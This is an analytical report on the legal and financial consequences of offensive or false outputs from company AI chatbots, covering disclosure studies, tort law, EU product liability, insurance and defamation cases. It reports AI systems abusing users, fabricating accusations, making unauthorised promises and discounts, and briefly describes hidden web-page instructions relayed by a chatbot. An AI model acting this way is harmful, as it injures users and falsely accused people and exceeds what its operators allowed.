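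Allmendinger and colleagues compared their 9,001 AI incidents with 18,229 SEC filings from 328 companies. They used AI models to label the incidents and the relevant passages in the filings with 24 types of risk, such as discrimination or toxic content, and tested the labels against a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident, so the researchers could see whether it had named that type of risk.

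| Named the type of risk before the incident | Named it afterwards | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%.

For offence, the researchers use the term "representational harm", meaning discriminatory or toxic content that affects groups or society. It excludes economic discrimination, such as refusing loans. An insult to one customer also falls outside this category, however demeaning it is. Before 2024, companies had failed to disclose the type of risk in 120 of 141 such incidents (85%). Since then, they have failed to do so in 2 of 62 (3%).

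A company could achieve this seemingly great improvement with one sentence in its filings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, warns in its filings that its AI work may bring "risks related to harmful content". The study counts the risk behind Gemini's message telling a Michigan student to die as disclosed both before and after the incident. Investors would learn little from such a warning, since most presumably knew already that Google's AI might produce something harmful.

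Most companies seem to have added AI risks to their disclosures because AI was suddenly in the news and other companies were adding them too, so the additions don't show that companies had discovered how expensive offence was. Of the 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, 94% came in 2023 or later, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous year. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Unpacking the AI Risks Disclosed in 2025 SEC Filings* reports that 380 companies in the S&P 500 added or expanded descriptions of AI risk that year, and at least 100 mentioned bias.

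Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) applied a stricter test in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*. They took 307 incidents at 21 companies and searched the company filings from the 12 months after each one for the incident itself or a resulting legal case. Companies described the incident in four cases and only a legal consequence in another three. These disclosures tended to involve large financial effects or formal legal proceedings. In two cases unrelated to offensive text, the property company Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for its self-driving car business, Cruise.

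An incident may be missing from a company's filings because it cost too little to matter to investors, or because it cost a lot and the company kept quiet. Allmendinger and colleagues observed disclosures but not costs, so they can't tell which. For the largest companies, a small cost seems the more likely explanation in most cases, since hiding a loss big enough to matter to investors would be a serious legal risk.

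Companies that buy their AI from someone else may be less prepared. They had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that had only supplied the system. A retailer may think its general warning about faulty products also covers its chatbot.

### Lost customers, withdrawn products and staff time

Some of the better measurements of lost business come from studies of data breaches. Celeny and colleagues cite earlier research in which banks lost deposits after a breach and other companies' sales fell sharply. Customers had a practical reason to leave, because they could lose money if they stayed. Someone who reads about a tasteless advert has no such reason, so the advert won't necessarily cause the same losses.

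A boycott is a closer comparison. Pauwels and colleagues mention that controversy over the retailer Target's Pride Month display in 2023 led to a boycott and the company's first fall in sales in six years. AI wasn't involved, and the boycott may not have caused the fall. Still, a survey about brand attitudes would miss this sort of loss. To measure it properly, a company could compare sales in places where many people had heard about the incident with sales in places where few had.

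The cost of withdrawing a product is hard to estimate, even when the withdrawal is public. Google stopped Gemini from drawing people, Microsoft removed its polls from news stories, and DPD switched off the AI part of its chat. Each company lost whatever the feature would have earned or saved. That could be close to nothing for an experimental poll, but a parcel company that turns off its chatbot in a busy week needs more people to answer customers. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a much larger withdrawal, Meta's closure of Facebook's face recognition in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million settlement. That settlement was over privacy, so it can't be used to estimate the value of the product Meta closed.

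None of the share-price studies measures the cost of staff time, but a company can calculate its own from payroll and timesheets. As a hypothetical example, if 20 people each spend three days dealing with an offensive advert, and each costs $600 a day, the total is $36,000. This leaves out the value of the work they would otherwise have done, which may be worth more than their wages.

General claims about cost deserve more suspicion. *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) lists fines, compensation, legal costs and lost market share among the consequences of AI incidents. One of its examples is a California law firm that had to pay $31,000 after submitting invented legal citations. This shows that a false output can cost a company money, but not that companies commonly lose market share.

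Consultants' estimates often sound more precise than they are. Pauwels and colleagues write that a data breach costs US retailers an average of $4.45 million. That figure appears to be the worldwide average for all industries in a 2023 report from IBM, which sells security services. The report was based on interviews at companies that had suffered breaches. Celeny and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 12,000 cyber events that found an average cost of $6 million but a median of only $170,000. A manager who budgeted $6 million for a typical event would therefore set aside far too much. Anybody who quotes an average cost for an offensive AI output should be able to say how many incidents it covers, who supplied the figures and what the median was.

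### The case that offence costs almost nothing

The evidence mostly suggests that these incidents cost large companies little. Song and colleagues found that fairness failures had the weakest effect on share prices, and that share prices fell less at large companies than at small ones. Most of the retailers' incidents had no visible effect on their share prices. The AI incidents that companies described to investors mainly involved large bills or legal proceedings. Low costs would also help explain why The BL:UF found so few documented policy changes after accusations of racial insensitivity.

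The share-price evidence can't prove that the cost is zero, though. If a company worth $200 billion loses $20 million because of an offensive advert, its value falls by 0.01%. Its share price may easily move by 1% on an ordinary day, so an event study wouldn't detect the loss. Investors are right to ignore a loss that small, but it should matter to the marketing director, who could have prevented it by showing the advert to 50 people.

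Small companies have more reason to worry. Event studies cover only companies with listed shares, and among these, Song and colleagues found larger losses at the smaller ones. An unlisted firm with three big clients could lose a third of its business if an incident embarrassed one of them, and none of these studies would include that loss.

The average cost of an incident can also be much higher than the cost of a typical one. Suppose 999 offensive outputs cost a company $50,000 each, and one costs it $100 million through a boycott or a lawsuit. The average is then about $150,000, and two-thirds of it comes from that single incident. A company that has had only 20 incidents, all of them cheap, still knows very little about its risk of an expensive one.

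The strongest objection to leaving the matter to investors is that they count only the company's losses. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that AI harms in general become material when somebody can make the company pay for them. Gemini's message frightened the Michigan student, but Alphabet's shareholders had no obvious reason to care. If offensive outputs cost large companies almost nothing, the companies have very little reason to prevent them for the sake of the share price.

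## When is the company legally at fault for what its AI said?

The law can make a company pay for harm that its shareholders would otherwise ignore. The injured person first has to show that the AI's words count as the company's own, which courts have mostly accepted readily. The person then usually has to show that the company was careless and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Most complaints about offensive outputs would fail because the law doesn't compensate the kind of harm involved.

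### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision concerns a false answer rather than an offensive one. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are reduced for people travelling because of a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could still claim the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its reply linked to a page where the airline ruled out claims after travel.

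Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for a partial refund within a week. In February 2023 an employee admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but the airline still refused the refund.

Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website, and that the airline was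 responsible for everything on it.

Once the chatbot's words were attributed to Air Canada, Moffatt still had to prove negligent misrepresentation. This requires a duty of care, a false or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty because it was selling Moffatt a service. He also found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full price, so the chatbot's answer caused the loss.

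The award was C$650.88, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. Two C$10 addition errors left Moffatt C$20 short.

The finding on reasonable care is the weakest part of the decision. Air Canada provided no information about how its chatbot worked, so Rivers could base the finding only on the chatbot's wrong answer and the airline's poor defence. An airline that submitted its test records might have done better.

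Lawyers disagree about how much *Moffatt v. Air Canada* matters. A small-claims tribunal decided it and can't bind other courts, so PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* goes too far in saying the case established that companies are liable for what their AI systems say on their behalf. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. In an email to other legal scholars, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem superficially. But Wong, in *Chatbots duty of care*, found no other legal authority that directly addressed the issue, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats the decision as a small step from older law on pre-programmed tools.

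The reasoning that a chatbot's words are the company's own applies well to offensive outputs. If an airline is responsible for its chatbot's refund advice, it is hard to see why it wouldn't be responsible for its chatbot's insults. But the rest of Moffatt's claim doesn't apply, because it depended on Moffatt relying on the chatbot's answer and losing money, and people don't rely on insults.

### What courts have decided since

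In May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany considered a more detailed version of the airline's defence in a case involving Aesthetify, a cosmetic-treatment company. Aesthetify belongs to two doctors who appear in the media as Dr Rick and Dr Nick. Its chatbot had told a user that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, though neither had that qualification, and then offered an appointment.

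According to the judgment, which the consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW obtained and published, Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that a contractor had built it, and that the contractor had trained it only on the company's own accurate material. The court held that the chatbot was a technical tool through which the company spoke to customers, and that the company had enough control over it. As proof of that control, the court cited how easily the company had stopped the false claims after the complaint, by adding an instruction to the system prompt and a filter for the word "specialist". The court also held the company responsible for its contractor's carelessness.

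This was a case under unfair-competition law, and nobody had to prove an injury. The court ordered the company to stop making the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter. CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the decision as not final in June 2026, with an appeal allowed to Germany's highest civil court.

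The judges did not decide whether a company is also liable for false replies that a user provokes with loaded questions. The question is relevant to the parcel company DPD, because Ashley Beauchamp had asked its chatbot to swear.

Later that month another German court attributed false statements in Google's AI search summaries to Google (LG München I, 2026). According to *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026), the court rejected the defence that users can check for themselves. Google said it would appeal, as Security Management reported.

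A Chinese court, by contrast, ruled for the company. A user of a general AI app asked about university admissions and got a wrong campus address. The app insisted that the address was right, promised to pay ¥100,000 (about $14,000) if it was wrong and invited the user to sue. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim in January 2026. Ivy Liang, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, writes that the judgment is final. The court reasoned that AI has no legal capacity, so it can't make a promise on its provider's behalf. It also found no fault, because the developer had a user agreement and disclaimers about inaccuracy, according to City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay*.

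Rivers and the Hangzhou judges agreed that a chatbot isn't a legal person but reached opposite results. This is partly because Air Canada could have checked its chatbot's answer against its own refund rules, while the developer of a general app can't verify the address of every campus in China. The Chinese user was also trying to enforce a promise the chatbot had made, and a promise is normally enforceable only if somebody intended to make it.

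In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa argues that companies should keep such promises anyway. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a business is bound by an agent it has led customers to trust, even if the agent exceeded its instructions. Her example, which comes from a Reddit post, is a small British shop whose chatbot offered an 80% discount after a customer had spent an hour persuading it. This example fits her argument poorly, because a customer who needs an hour to get a discount probably suspects the chatbot shouldn't give it. Apparent authority is also little help with offensive outputs, because no customer believes a parcel company has authorised its chatbot to swear.

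American courts had apparently not decided a case like Moffatt's by June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). In California, a 2025 law, AB 316, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, that something else caused it or that somebody else was partly to blame. DLA Piper suspects that courts are moving towards strict liability, meaning liability without fault, for chatbots on companies' own websites. The results in Canada and Germany fit strict liability better than the reasoning does, since Rivers did look for carelessness, even if he needed little evidence to find it.

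### Negligence, step by step

Suppose a gym chain puts a diet chatbot on its website without testing it. A customer asks for help losing weight, and the chatbot tells her that she is disgusting and should stop eating.

She must first show that the gym owed her a duty of care. A business that gives customers advice about their bodies almost certainly has to take reasonable care not to injure them. Courts are more reluctant to recognise a duty when words cause only distress or financial loss.

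The next requirement is breach, which means that the gym fell below the standard of a reasonable company. The best recent guide for England is a July 2026 statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group of lawyers. It isn't binding, but judges may find it persuasive. According to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*, the taskforce thinks a court should look for careless decisions in design, testing and deployment rather than judge the output itself. Launching an untested chatbot that gives diet advice is a clear example of such a decision.

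Under this approach, a gym that tested its chatbot thoroughly might owe nothing for advice that would have made it liable if an employee had given it. Employers are vicariously liable for their employees, so if a receptionist carelessly injures a customer at work, the gym pays even if it trained the receptionist perfectly. The taskforce says this rule doesn't apply to an AI tool, because the tool isn't a person. Judges may not tolerate this difference between employees and chatbots for long, and the Hamm court avoided it by treating the chatbot's words as the company's own conduct.

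The third step is causation. The customer has to show that she probably wouldn't have been harmed if the gym had taken care. If the chatbot insults one overweight customer in ten, a morning of testing would have exposed the problem. If it does so once in a million replies, reasonable testing would probably have missed it, and the customer would do better to argue that the gym should have installed a filter.

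The gym might also argue that nobody could have predicted this particular reply. The taskforce accepts that a company may escape liability for unforeseeable harm. But CMS's *UKJT consultation* reports that the taskforce's draft defined AI partly by the "unpredictable relationship between the input and output". A company that deploys a system it knows is unpredictable can't easily claim to be surprised by what it says. Only the general type of harm needs to be foreseeable, and cruel remarks about weight from a diet chatbot surely are.

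The last step is to show harm. The customer has a good claim if she stops eating and ends up in hospital, but probably has none if she only cries and cancels her membership.

### Why hurt feelings are seldom enough

English courts don't usually award damages in negligence for distress, fear or humiliation alone. The claimant needs a recognised psychiatric illness or another injury. Canadian courts don't require a diagnosis, but the mental disturbance has to be serious and prolonged.

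A Canadian case shows how demanding this can be. A man called Mustapha developed a depressive illness after seeing a dead fly in a sealed bottle of drinking water. The trial judge awarded him more than C$340,000. In 2008 the Supreme Court of Canada agreed that he was ill and that the supplier had been careless, but denied him damages because it wasn't foreseeable that a person of ordinary resilience would react that way.

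Most of the well-known chatbot incidents fall well short of causing psychiatric injury. Beauchamp enjoyed himself, and callers who heard about Olive's relatives were irritated. The Michigan student whom Gemini told to die said he was frightened for more than a day, which is serious but probably not a psychiatric injury. The position would be different if he, or a more vulnerable user, had become ill or attempted suicide. Claims over offensive adverts would be harder still, because the adverts demean a group and no single member may be able to show more than anger.

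One exception is that English courts award modest sums for distress when peace of mind was an important purpose of a contract, as with a ruined holiday. A funeral company whose chatbot mocked a grieving customer might therefore have to pay something. Another is an old rule in some American states that railways and other carriers are liable when their employees grossly insult passengers. A chatbot isn't an employee, so a court would have to extend the rule to cover chatbots.

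Negligence law generally does not compensate hurt feelings, usually on the grounds that they are common, easy to exaggerate and hard to value. Those reasons are good when a shop assistant is rude to one customer, but weaker when a chatbot insults 100,000 people, because the total harm may be large even though no individual's harm is worth a lawsuit. Still, compensating everyone who takes offence would give companies a strong incentive to block anything that might upset anyone. A regulator enforcing a written rule seems better suited to this kind of harm than a court awarding damages, and discrimination and advertising law already provide such rules for some outputs.

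### How much care is reasonable?

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand had to decide whether a barge owner should have kept somebody on board a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank. He proposed that a precaution is due when

B < P × L

where B is its cost, P is the probability of an accident and L is the resulting loss. Since precautions usually reduce a risk without removing it, the useful version compares B with the fall in expected loss.

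Suppose testing a chatbot costs $40,000 and reduces the chance of a $2 million loss to other people from 5% to 2%. The expected loss falls by $60,000, from $100,000 to $40,000. That is more than the testing costs, so a company that skips the testing is negligent under the Hand test. If another $40,000 of testing would reduce the chance only from 2% to 1%, the expected loss would fall by just $20,000, and the company could reasonably stop.

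A court would leave the company's own reputational loss out of this sum, because negligence concerns the risks a company imposes on others. A sensible finance director would still count it. If the incident would also cost the company $3 million in lost business, the first round of testing would save it a further $90,000 on average.

The test therefore fits offensive outputs awkwardly. A profanity filter would have cost DPD very little, but the swearing caused almost no legally recognised harm to weigh against that cost. If 100,000 customers would each pay a dollar to avoid an insult, an economist could put $100,000 into the formula, but customers who suffered only hurt feelings would still have no claim.

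Judges rarely do the arithmetic, and nobody outside the company can reliably estimate P for its chatbot, so the formula is more useful as a list of what to argue about. The Hamm court used a similar list when it considered, as an alternative basis for its decision, whether Aesthetify should have checked its chatbot before launch. It weighed the size of the danger, the importance of the interest at stake and the effort needed, and also the company's commercial interest in the activity. Patients were bound to ask about qualifications, mistakes could affect their health, and the problem was easy to fix, so the company should have fixed it before launch.

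### Do other companies' scandals raise the standard?

A published incident makes the next one more foreseeable. Before Microsoft's Tay in 2016, a company whose chatbot learned from strangers could have said that nobody expected them to teach it racism, but companies can no longer use that excuse. A company's own incidents count for more because it certainly knows about them. Air Canada told Moffatt that it had noted the misleading answer, so a second customer who received the same answer a year later would have an even stronger case.

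Public databases contain thousands of AI incidents, and after any failure a lawyer can find one that resembles it. If each incident created a new duty, no company could have tested enough. A fair court would ask whether the earlier incident involved a similar system and use, and a precaution that a company of this size could afford.

Following common practice isn't a complete defence either. In 1932 Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable after they lost coal barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and most other tug owners didn't supply them. Hand wrote that a whole industry may lag in adopting new and available devices. Reply filters may be today's equivalent of those radios, since they are cheap, widely available and well understood.

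Ignoring a voluntary standard, such as NIST's risk framework, doesn't prove negligence, but a claimant's lawyer can use the standard to question the company's conduct. Liang expects Chinese courts to increasingly judge providers by the country's generative-AI rules and its emerging national standards. She advises companies to keep incident logs and old versions of their warnings so they can show a court what they did at the time.

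Fixing a fault quickly can also create evidence against the company. The Hamm court treated Aesthetify's repair as evidence that the company could have prevented the false claims. US federal courts generally don't let claimants use later repairs to prove negligence, partly so that companies won't hesitate to make them. A German company should still fix its chatbot, since leaving it unchanged would be far worse.

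### When the chatbot is a defective product

Under product liability, the injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the company was careless. The main legal change for AI is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that companies first supply or bring into use in the EU after 9 December 2026.

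The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use online and don't pay for. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect, taking into account foreseeable use and misuse. A manufacturer can't avoid liability by listing every possible danger in a warning. If a case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect once the claimant has shown that one is likely.

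The types of damage are much narrower than the types of product:

| Covered | Not covered on its own |
|---|---|
| Death and physical injury | Insult, embarrassment or anger |
| Medically recognised damage to psychological health | Discrimination |
| Damage to private property | Invasion of privacy |
| Loss of data not used for professional purposes | Purely financial loss |

Moffatt's claim would fail under these rules because the loss was purely financial. A claim over a racist advert would also fail. A user who developed a psychiatric illness after a chatbot told them to die might succeed. The preamble refers to medically certified damage that affects a person's general health and could require therapy.

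A chatbot's provider could argue, even against that user, that an abusive reply is information and therefore not a product. The preamble says that information is not a product, and gives the content of e-books as an example. The EU's Court of Justice had reached a similar result in 2021, after an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that bad advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

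The argument looks weaker for a chatbot because its software produces the words itself, whereas the newspaper only published a horseradish column written by a herbal-medicine expert from a religious order. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm the product causes. No court has yet ruled on this question, and the answer may determine whether the directive matters for chatbots at all.

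A chatbot launched earlier may not stay under the old rules. The directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as new, and a software update or the AI's continued learning can amount to such a modification. Moving an old chatbot to a new model in 2027 could therefore bring it under the directive.

Other countries apply product liability differently. The UK taskforce thinks product liability probably matters only when AI is part of a physical product, such as a household appliance, according to Slaughter and May. The Hangzhou court classed generative AI as a service, so China's strict product liability doesn't apply to it. In the US, people who allege that chatbots damaged their mental health have mainly sued AI companies under product-liability theories, DLA Piper reports.

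### Dividing the bill

When a customer has a good claim, the provider, the deployer and sometimes the user may all have contributed to the harm. It makes sense to start dividing responsibility by looking at what each of them controlled. The provider trained the model and can change how readily it produces abuse. The deployer chose the system prompt, the filter and what the model is used for. A shop that turns off a filter supplied with the model therefore has little reason to blame the provider for abuse the filter would have caught.

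Under English law, the claim would often fall on the company that deployed the AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises the taskforce's view that developers of general-purpose models won't usually be liable for unforeseeable harm further down the chain. Insults from a diet company's AI are probably more foreseeable to that company than to the developer of a model that is also used for coding and translation.

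The EU directive makes it easier to hold both the company and its supplier liable. A company that puts its own name on a chatbot can count as its manufacturer, and the supplier of a defective component, such as the model, is liable too. The injured person can claim the whole amount from either. Neither can use a contract to limit what it owes that person, though contracts can affect how the companies split the compensation.

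Users who are negligent can lose part of their compensation. The taskforce also thinks a developer or deployer is unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses an AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company should have prevented the misuse. Under the directive, however, a manufacturer is just as liable to the victim when a stranger exploits a security weakness. For example, if somebody hides abusive instructions in a web page and a defective chatbot passes the abuse on to another person, who becomes ill, that person can still claim compensation from the manufacturer.

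Contracts between companies can change who finally pays. Suppose a shop's customer suffers a $100,000 loss that the law compensates, and a court holds the provider 60% responsible, the shop 30% and the customer 10%. The customer collects $90,000 from the shop. The shop then asks the provider for its $60,000 share, but their contract caps what the provider owes the shop at one year's fees, which are $12,000.

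| | Share of fault | Share of the loss without the cap | Share of the loss with the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 60% | $60,000 | $12,000 |
| Shop | 30% | $30,000 | $78,000 |
| Customer | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |

The shop could have asked for an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's losses. Several large AI providers have offered business customers indemnities for copyright claims, but those don't help when a chatbot abuses somebody. A small shop is unlikely to negotiate anything better with a large provider. It may have more luck with the firm that built its chatbot, as Aesthetify might with its contractor. *Contentious AI* (Flack and Hughes, 2026) advises companies that build AI into what they sell to document clearly who is responsible for it.

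Disclaimers to customers are less reliable than liability caps between companies. They helped the developer in Hangzhou, but the Hamm court wasn't persuaded that customers know to distrust AI. It observed that Aesthetify would hardly have installed a chatbot if customers didn't believe its answers. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract terms but didn't provide a copy of them. A notice that AI can make mistakes warns people about errors such as wrong refund dates, but few would read it as a warning that the AI may tell them to die.

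### Insurance

Ordinary liability insurance pays when a company is legally liable, so it does little for a company whose only problem is that people are offended. It doesn't usually cover the cost of withdrawing an advert, apologising or losing customers. Its main value in an offence case may be paying for lawyers, because a company has to defend itself even against a hopeless claim.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, prepared optional generative AI exclusions that insurers could add to general liability policies from January 2026. One removes cover for "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation and is therefore the part of the policy most likely to matter when words cause the harm. In July 2026, a court refused to dismiss a defamation claim against Google over AI, according to Claims Journal's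 *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). The same month, Claims Journal ran a story headlined "Interest in AI Exclusions Growing With Omnipresent Risk".

In 2025 insurers at Lloyd's of London also began to offer a specialist policy, developed by the start-up Armilla, for claims arising from underperforming AI tools. It was designed to pay when a system had become worse than it was at the start, so a chatbot that had always sent one abusive reply in a million might not qualify. A company buying any such policy should describe to the insurer the worst reply its chatbot could plausibly send, and get a written answer on whether the policy would cover it. It should ask the same about an advert that AI drafted and an employee approved, since a broadly worded exclusion could apply to both.

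## Which other laws reach offensive outputs?

In most democracies, a company may lawfully publish something insulting or tasteless, so anyone who takes it to court over an offensive output has to prove more than offence. But some countries make particular kinds of offensive speech a crime. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked posts in which Grok had insulted President Erdoğan, because insulting the president is a crime in Turkey. That November, French prosecutors added Grok's posts about the gas chambers at Auschwitz to an investigation of X, because denying the Holocaust is a crime in France.

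Elsewhere, the extra element usually comes from one of these laws:

| Law | What someone must show | Who can bring the case | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defamation | A damaging false statement about an identifiable person or company reached somebody else | The person or company described | Damages, sometimes a court order to stop |
| Equality law | Worse treatment, or degrading conduct, connected to a characteristic such as race or disability | The person affected, sometimes a public agency | Compensation, which in Britain covers hurt feelings |
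| Consumer law | A business misled people | Customers, competitors or a regulator | Penalties, refunds, a court order to stop |
| Online-safety law | A platform did too little about illegal or harmful content | A regulator | Fines and orders to change the service |

### Defamation

Most offensive outputs are not defamatory. "You are useless" is an insult, not a factual claim. If a bank's chatbot calls a customer a thief in a private chat, nobody else has seen the accusation. Voyager's advert stereotyped Pasifika in general, so it would be hard for any individual to argue that it was about them.

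The main AI cases all concern false accusations. Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely said he had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. A journalist named Riehl had asked it to summarise a real lawsuit, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was made up. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, lists three independent grounds for the ruling: a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he could not show any harm.

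Any one of these grounds would have been enough to defeat the claim, which limits what other companies can learn from the case. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman points out that Walters admitted under questioning that he had suffered no actual damage. Goldman thinks Walters should have dropped the claim then.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, has much better evidence of harm. It says Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it, and cited web pages that did not contain that claim. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the complaint describes a customer who cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the summary was wrong. In PPC Land's *Minnesota solar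 company sues Google over false AI generated claims*, the chief executive says competitors also repeated the false claim to potential customers.

Wolf River puts its losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. A few cancelled contracts account for only a small part of those totals, so it will have to show that many other customers stayed away because of Google. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to a Minnesota state court because Google had moved it to federal court almost two months after the 30-day deadline. The ruling didn't address the merits.

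### Whose fault is a sentence that nobody wrote?

Bloomberg Law's *When AI Prompts Are Evidence, Should Old Rules Apply?* (2025) describes chatbot output as content that "feels authored, although no human wrote it". This is a problem for American defamation law, which depends on what the publisher knew. An ordinary person or company usually has to show that the publisher was negligent, while a public figure has to show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Wolf River is probably not well known enough to count as a public figure, so it would only have to show negligence, as Futurism's *Pants on Fire* notes.

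The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) explains that the company's state of mind counts, not the AI's. But normally nobody at the company has read the AI's statement before it goes out.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a program it knew would make things up. The court replied that this would make OpenAI liable "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk of errors", which is strict liability. That answer is fair but incomplete. Newspapers also know they will print some mistakes, but a newspaper has an editor who reads each article, and a chatbot's developer has removed that step. The developer's care has to go into design, testing and handling complaints. Walters produced no evidence of what a reasonable developer would do in those areas, and didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who called its efforts industry-leading. Goldman adds that OpenAI more or less sets the industry's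 standard, so it will nearly always meet that standard.

A complaint makes fault easier to prove. Robby Starbuck, an activist against corporate diversity programmes, first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. He dropped that case after a settlement in 2025. That October he sued Google over 22 statements, including that he had shot a man and abused an ex-wife who does not exist. Google doesn't argue that any of them is true.

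In July 2026, a Delaware judge refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026). Starbuck says he wrote to Google's legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025, before the first statement he is suing over, which dates from 14 August. The judge held that Starbuck might be able to prove actual malice if the letters identified these falsehoods and reached the people responsible, and those people could have acted but didn't. Starbuck will eventually have to prove that those people knew, and showing that Google as a whole received a letter won't be enough.

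The ruling lets Starbuck's claim proceed without finding that Google defamed him. At this stage, Delaware requires only that a claim be possible, and Adams applied that test generously. Starbuck alleges that 2,843,917 people received false statements about him, a number he got from Google's AI. Google objected that he calls the AI a liar in the rest of his complaint. A language model doesn't normally have access to a record of what it told other users, so it probably made up the number, but the judge let the allegation stand for now. The court also did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, because Google assumed that it can for the purposes of its motion.

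Notice is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a newspaper. An editor who learns that an article is false can delete it. A chatbot generates a new reply each time, so if a company suppresses the shooting story, a later reply may include a false claim about a restraining order instead. Google can argue that it never knew about the second falsehood. Starbuck would answer that Google knew its AI kept falsely linking him to crimes, and could have stopped it from discussing his criminal record at all. His answer seems better when the complaints are repeated and specific. It is weaker for the statements of 14 August, two days after the second letter, than for the last statement, nine weeks after that letter.

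Companies also rely on warnings that AI can make mistakes. Google told a federal judge in Chicago in January 2026 that ordinary users would not believe its AI Overviews conveyed facts, according to Mealey's *Google* (2026). That argument is odd because the feature appears at the top of the world's most popular search engine, and Wolf River's customer apparently believed it. In Walters, the warnings counted because evidence showed that Riehl had seen them and had encountered false answers before. Adams declined to consider Google's warnings without evidence of what users had seen.

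Another claim over AI Overviews comes from James Keene, whose life inspired a television drama. He says Google reported that he was serving a life sentence for murder. A judge let part of his case proceed in September 2026, and he filed an amended complaint on 14 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene v. Google* (2026).

Claimants in England and most of Australia don't have to prove fault, but they do have to show serious harm to their reputation. Walters would therefore probably have lost there too, but Wolf River would have a stronger case. Prompt correction still helps the company. Google quickly corrected a summary that named an illustrator as the alleged murderer of a missing three-year-old, according to UTS (2026). A Munich court ruled against Google after it left up false claims linking two publishers to fraudulent schemes, even though the publishers had sent a formal demand, Security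 Management reports.

### Discrimination and harassment

Equality law can cover insults that fall outside defamation and negligence law. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, harassment is unwanted conduct related to a characteristic such as race, sex or disability that has the purpose or effect of violating someone's dignity, or of creating a degrading or offensive environment for them. Effect alone is enough, which matters for AI because a chatbot has no purpose to prove. A court considers how the person felt and whether it was reasonable for the conduct to have that effect.

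The Act covers customers as well as staff and job applicants, and its compensation can include injured feelings. Tribunals' guideline for less serious employment claims brought from April 2025 was £1,200 to £12,100. A customer could therefore have a claim worth bringing if a bank's chatbot mocked her disability, but not if it only called her an idiot.

The Act's ban on harassing customers does not cover religion or sexual orientation. A hotel whose chatbot refused to discuss a same-sex wedding would still break the law, because treating the couple worse than others is discrimination.

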